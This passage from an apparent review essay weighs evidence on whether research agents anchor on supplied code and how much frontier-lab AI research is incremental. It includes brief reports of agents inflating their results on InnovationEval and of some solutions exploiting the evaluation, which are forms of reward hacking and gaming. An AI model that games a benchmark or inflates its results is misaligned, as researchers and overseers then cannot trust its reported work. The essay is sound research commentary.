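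Agents that had greater reach, improved early, or concentrated on a few directions tended to finish with higher scores. The number of distinct kinds of solution, the running time, and the amount of text the model processed had no significant association with the score.

In the eight-task version, agents did better when the versions they produced were more spread out around their own average, which had seemed to favour variety. But that measure also rises when an agent moves steadily away from the baseline in one direction, so the earlier result might have reflected distance from the baseline more than variety.

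Success could cause an agent's code to end up further from the baseline, rather than the reverse, so it doesn't follow that agents should make bolder changes. A successful Autoresearch run moves further from the baseline with each improvement it keeps, even if no single edit is bold, while an unsuccessful one continues to edit the original code and stays close to it.

The distance between two programs is also only a rough guide to the distance between their methods. A new loss function might take two lines and change how the whole model learns, while reorganising a data loader could alter hundreds of lines without affecting the method. Comparing the agents' first few proposals, before any scores come back, would measure more cleanly how bold each agent's proposals are.

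### Open-ended research without a supplied method

Supplied code can't be the only reason agents explore so little if agents given only a question also settle quickly on one approach. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the main questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and had an agent write its own paper on each. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's papers.

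One question was about the structure and control of language models' personas. The other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tabular data can handle. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with full internet access, $3,000 for model use and separate GPU credits. The researchers who set the questions gave no hints about promising approaches.

The agent handled the engineering. It ran hundreds of experiments, repaired GPU machines that kept crashing and compiled complete papers. People had to fix one bug in the scaffold, and later extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agent to get stuck on errors.

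The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, and one objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after testing a few without success.

Both reviewers said that the agent's first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches, so a lack of initial ideas wasn't the main problem. But the agent tested these hypotheses on small datasets, which it had often made up or picked by hand, and dropped them when the results were poor. It started with the most ambitious idea each time, so early rejection left it with the weaker ones. In the persona project, it had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both projects ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

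The agent responded to feedback mostly by narrowing its claims and adding caveats, and it didn't change direction. Its reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance, and many of the subagent's criticisms matched those the human reviewers made later. Kirgis and colleagues saw similar failures when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers weren't neutral, since they knew that an AI system had written the papers and they had spent months on their own answers. Still, both scores were so low that some bias is unlikely to have changed the verdict. The lack of a human comparison is a bigger problem, because nobody knows how good a paper a capable researcher new to the topic could write in six days.

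Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and their agent tended to abandon its more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. In InnovationEval, by contrast, both agents inflated their results. One possible reason is that InnovationEval gave agents a number to raise, but the two studies also used different models in their main experiments.

### Does supplied code anchor agents?

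An agent is anchored if the supplied method keeps it from a better one that it would otherwise have found. Small changes to the supplied method don't prove anchoring, because the agent may have no better idea or the method may already be close to the best available.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examines 252 solutions by research agents and, after manual review, classes three of them (1.2%) as novel. Sixteen others exploited the evaluation. The three novel solutions came from looking at the task differently and contained no new technical building blocks. The rarity of new methods is weak evidence that agents anchor on the supplied code, because most human improvements also combine known techniques and the paper gives no comparable figure for humans.

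Failures to improve a strong program are ambiguous in the same way. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, agents had to shorten the training of a small image classifier. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve the record script, which took 1.98 seconds, so the testers gave them an older one that took 2.59. The models may have anchored on the record script's approach, or the script may have left very little to improve. If a model failed with the record script but got below 1.98 seconds starting from the older one, that would be good evidence of anchoring.

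Other tests gave mixed results on whether stronger starting code helps. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 probably finished with slower programs when Anthropic gave them optimized code and a different prompt, but Recursive's system did better on autoresearch when it started from the stronger script.

Pushing agents away from the supplied method won't necessarily help them. *InnoGym* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scores how much a solution improves on the best known one, and separately how much its method differs from all known ones. Some of the agents tested produced unusual methods, but these were too fragile to improve results much. Those agents used models that are now old, but the newer agents in Prime Intellect's novelty-check session made no progress either.

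A direct experiment would give agents the same problem with three kinds of starter code:

- a working program that uses method A
- a working program that uses a different method, B, and scores equally well
- the same code for loading data and scoring results, but no method

Reviewers who didn't know which version an agent had received would then classify its final method. They could use a scale like the one in *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), where the lowest level is a tweak to a human solution and the highest is an approach unlike any of the human solutions. If agents mostly ended with variants of whichever method they were given, A or B, the starter code would clearly be influencing their choice.

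Steering is harmful only if it lowers the final score, so the third group matters most. Its agents would have to write a first method themselves, and they should get enough extra time to do so. If they then found better methods than the other two groups, the supplied code would have been holding agents back. If their methods were more varied but worse, the code would have narrowed the search in a useful way. Each group would need many runs, because the differences between groups could easily be smaller than the variation between runs of the same agent.

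## How much frontier lab research is improvement of existing code

On InnovationEval, agents fell well short of a new method developed by humans, even though they had working code to build on. How much this weakness matters to a frontier lab depends on how much of the lab's research is invention rather than improvement of its existing code.

One argument for supplying code is that it makes a test realistic. A lab already has programs for training, testing and serving models, and each new model builds on earlier ones. Hardly anyone there starts from scratch, so an agent that can improve a working program can do a large part of the job.

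Besides improving existing code, researchers at frontier labs have to choose which problem to work on, build infrastructure that the lab doesn't have yet, and judge whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a training run that costs millions of dollars. In most benchmarks, the designers have made those choices before the agent starts.

No frontier lab appears to have published a breakdown of how its researchers spend their time, which would help to settle how much of their research is improvement of existing code. The labs have instead published figures on code and agent use, which are easier to count.

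### What the job includes

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop with lab researchers, policy experts and forecasters. Toner and colleagues found little data on what AI research consists of, so they used the two main research jobs at the labs as a rough guide. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs, find efficiency gains, build simulated environments and collect data. A test in which an agent speeds up a training script covers one of the engineers' activities, finding efficiency gains.

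In 2025, AI was already helping most with the engineers' tasks, and some of that work was making new things. One lab employee at the workshop had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have made himself.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work more finely, into more than sixty tasks in six categories. O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 jobs in the US economy into tasks, and Epoch AI wanted something similar for frontier AI research. The table compares the six categories with what an agent has to do in the NanoGPT speedrun.

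| Category | Work at a lab | In the NanoGPT speedrun |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | The organiser sets the goal, and the agent picks the next experiment |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | The agent does this |
| Build | Code and datasets | The agent edits one script and may not change the data |
| Run | Training runs, hardware, serving | The agent starts short runs on working machines |
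| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside research | The agent mostly compares running times and losses |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Very little |

Epoch AI's researchers built the list from published work and brainstorming. They also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it with little or no human involvement), and describe these ratings as quite subjective. The list helps identify tasks that a benchmark leaves out, but it can't show what share of research is incremental because it doesn't record how long anyone spends on each task.

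### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses Epoch AI's categories to classify, by type of work, the text that the company's researchers generated with coding agents, measured in tokens. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share.

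This measures agent use, so it doesn't show that research is mostly code. Researchers may do the planning themselves because agents are bad at it. Planning also takes few words, since a decision to cancel a project fits in one sentence, while the project's code might run to thousands of lines. The coding category also doesn't separate changes to existing programs from new programs.

OpenAI's other figures mostly measure activity. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday in the research organisation, and the median researcher used more than $600 of model time a day at public prices. Experiments per person were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, although the company notes that it also had much more compute.

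OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks and how long each task would have taken a person. In more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours, a person had stepped in at least once. The classifier left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, and a small correction counts the same as a change of plan. Even so, the figure suggests that most benchmarks are harder than the job in one respect, because their agents work without a researcher to redirect them.

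OpenAI says it has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Benchmarks with supplied code and a fixed metric cover much the same kind of work. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

### Code written by AI at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

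As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because a count of lines doesn't measure quality.

Neither figure measures how much of the work is incremental. A new training system and a one-line bug fix both count towards the 80%. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced a class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. This is useful product maintenance, but it doesn't necessarily lead to a better model.

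Another of Anthropic's examples is closer to research. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the debugging setting responsible in about two hours. This would normally take two or three days. The work started from existing code, which fits the realism argument, but a speedup test wouldn't include it because there was no program to make faster. Anthropic's CoBench tests this kind of diagnosis.

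Google DeepMind's account is more cautious. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is compatible with Anthropic's 80%, which measures how much code AI wrote, not whether a person was involved. If an engineer directs Claude and checks its work, the resulting code would count toward both percentages. Like Anthropic's figure, the 88% covers changes of every size and purpose.

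Google DeepMind also reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, so a lab can hand over most of its code-writing to AI without obviously improving its models faster. The company's view may have changed since then. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

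Staff surveys are a weak substitute for measuring progress. When Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In a May report on its own survey of AI use, METR (2026) notes that people in an earlier study overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR (2026) had also criticised the sample size and question framing of a survey in Anthropic's February risk report. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* suggests having an outside party run such surveys.

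### METR's assessment of Anthropic

How fast a lab's models improve is a better measure than code or opinion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines this. In an 11-week project, METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

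Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. If progress still nearly doubled, mostly because of AI, then AI must be very valuable for work that people direct. This supports the argument that benchmarks with supplied code are realistic, since they test agents on tasks that someone else has defined.

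However, METR doesn't say which stages of training sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR had separate data on pre-training and reinforcement learning. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell whether the gains came from many small improvements or a few large ones.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning runs as follows, with round numbers for illustration:

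1. Models improve because of more training compute and better methods. Suppose each normally adds one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, doubling the total to four requires three units from better methods, so methods have to improve three times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Tripling it without extra compute therefore takes 3², or nine, times as much labour.

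Cotra's range for this step is four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner.

By Amdahl's law, researchers could work ten times as fast only if the tasks that AI doesn't speed up had taken at most 10% of their time. That would mean either that choosing problems and judging results was a small part of their work or that AI now speeds up those tasks too. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast, the same two steps give a labour speedup of about 3.2, and the tasks without AI help could have taken up to 31% of researchers' time. Both limits are rough because they assume researchers still do the same mix of work.

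### Choosing problems and judging results at scale

Anthropic says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing goals.

In one experiment, agents worked on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor (0) and a strong model trained on correct answers (1). Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, which goes well beyond tuning a script. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, two parts of research that critics say tests with supplied code leave out. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

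The other test used 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher took an unhelpful detour. Models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared the proposal with the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5 had the better proposal 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, these figures don't show that the models have better judgement than researchers overall, but the improvement between models is some evidence that their judgement is getting better.

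For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former lab researchers to imagine that AI gave their company 900 times as much labour. They thought progress might be only 2 to 20 times as fast, mainly because experiments would still need compute and time to run.

The interviewees expected small experiments to benefit most, since writing the code is often the part that takes the most work. But small experiments can mislead. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-2, so a researcher who tested it only on a GPT-2-sized model might have dropped it.

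These interviews are poor evidence of how researchers divide their time now, because they date from March 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, and the interviewers found all five people through their own networks. But some methods work only at scale, whatever coding tools researchers use, and this limits what an agent can learn from a script that trains in five minutes.

### Small steps and large ones

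Anthropic argues that ideas such as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Two studies have measured how much past improvement came from large steps versus small ones, and their results differ.

Both use compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 20, the gain is 5x. Gains multiply, so each change's share of the total is the logarithm of its gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain.

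In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to the results of 230 language models, 103 of them transformers. They estimated that methods had become roughly 20,000 times as efficient in about a decade, and that the transformer contributed a factor of 7. That is about 20% of the total on a log scale (log(7)/log(20,000)), or nearly two years of progress. Most of the gain came from other changes.

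In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes improved compute efficiency by less than 2x. Because the improvements overlapped, their combined gain over an older design was 7.9x, rather than the 21.7x predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

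The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design, at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extended this trend to the amounts of compute that labs used in 2023 and added the other known improvements, for a total gain of 3,360x. The last column of the table gives the shares recalculated for someone who starts with an early transformer.

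| Change | Gain | Share of total | Share, starting from an early transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352x | 72% | |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7x | 16% | 58% |
| All other changes | 2.6x | 12% | 42% |
| Total | 3,360x | 100% | 100% (9.5x) |

Two large steps therefore account for 88% of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues disagree with Ho and colleagues partly about the transformer. They put its gain at 7x but cite a figure of 60x from Ho's study, which would raise the transformer's share of a 20,000-fold gain from 20% to about 41%.

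The second large step, known as Chinchilla scaling, shows that the size of a code change is a poor guide to its value. Researchers had been training models too large for the amount of text they used. Correcting this takes little more than changing two numbers in an existing script, but someone first had to work out how the best balance between model size and training text changes with scale. An agent could make the edit in seconds, but it would be hard for it to know that the new numbers were right.

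The last column shows that the share of progress from smaller changes depends on the starting point. Labs already use transformers, and from that starting point the smaller changes account for 42% of a much lower total. The 42% figure is a better guide to a lab's work than the 12%, although it covers progress only up to 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues' transformers had at most 29 million parameters, so their result relies on a long extrapolation. They focused on network design and didn't count improvements in data selection. Their study also doesn't cover post-training, where agents now do some of their research. Neither study measured labour. If a handful of people make a large step while hundreds make small ones, most research time goes into small steps, even if most of the gain comes from the large one.

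At the frontier, more compute also matters at least as much as better methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) uses a regression to divide benchmark gains between training compute, methods that all companies share and methods particular to one company. Growth in compute explains more than the whole increase in frontier scores, because some other factors in the regression are negative. Among smaller models, methods matter much more. The training compute needed for a score of about 17% fell roughly 50-fold, with shared and company-specific methods contributing about equally. The analysis doesn't separate small steps from large ones, but it suggests that much frontier work consists of making existing methods run at greater scale. This work improves existing code, but a benchmark with one GPU can't reproduce it.

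### Two readings of the evidence

One view is that research at a frontier lab is mostly incremental, and that agents that improve supplied code are already doing the work that makes models better. METR's assessment is the best evidence for this, because it measures the models' progress and finds that AI has a large effect on it even before AI can do the most important work alone. However, the assessment covers only one company, and readers can't check most of its evidence.

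On the other reading, agents have taken over the part of research that is easiest to define, while progress still depends on people's choices. Google DeepMind's October report fits this view, since AI was writing most of the code there without a significant speed-up. Gundlach and colleagues trace a large share of past gains to two changes, which also fits.

Giving agents starter code is realistic, because labs do begin with working code. The realism argument is weaker for the other things that benchmarks supply, such as an agreed goal, a single number to raise and a quick way to test each change. Anthropic's training test, where the 52-fold speedup was measured, supplied all three.

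The proportions will also change as agents improve. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the main limit on progress. Even if most research was incremental in 2026, people may soon spend most of their own time choosing problems and judging results, the skills that tests that supply starting code measure least.
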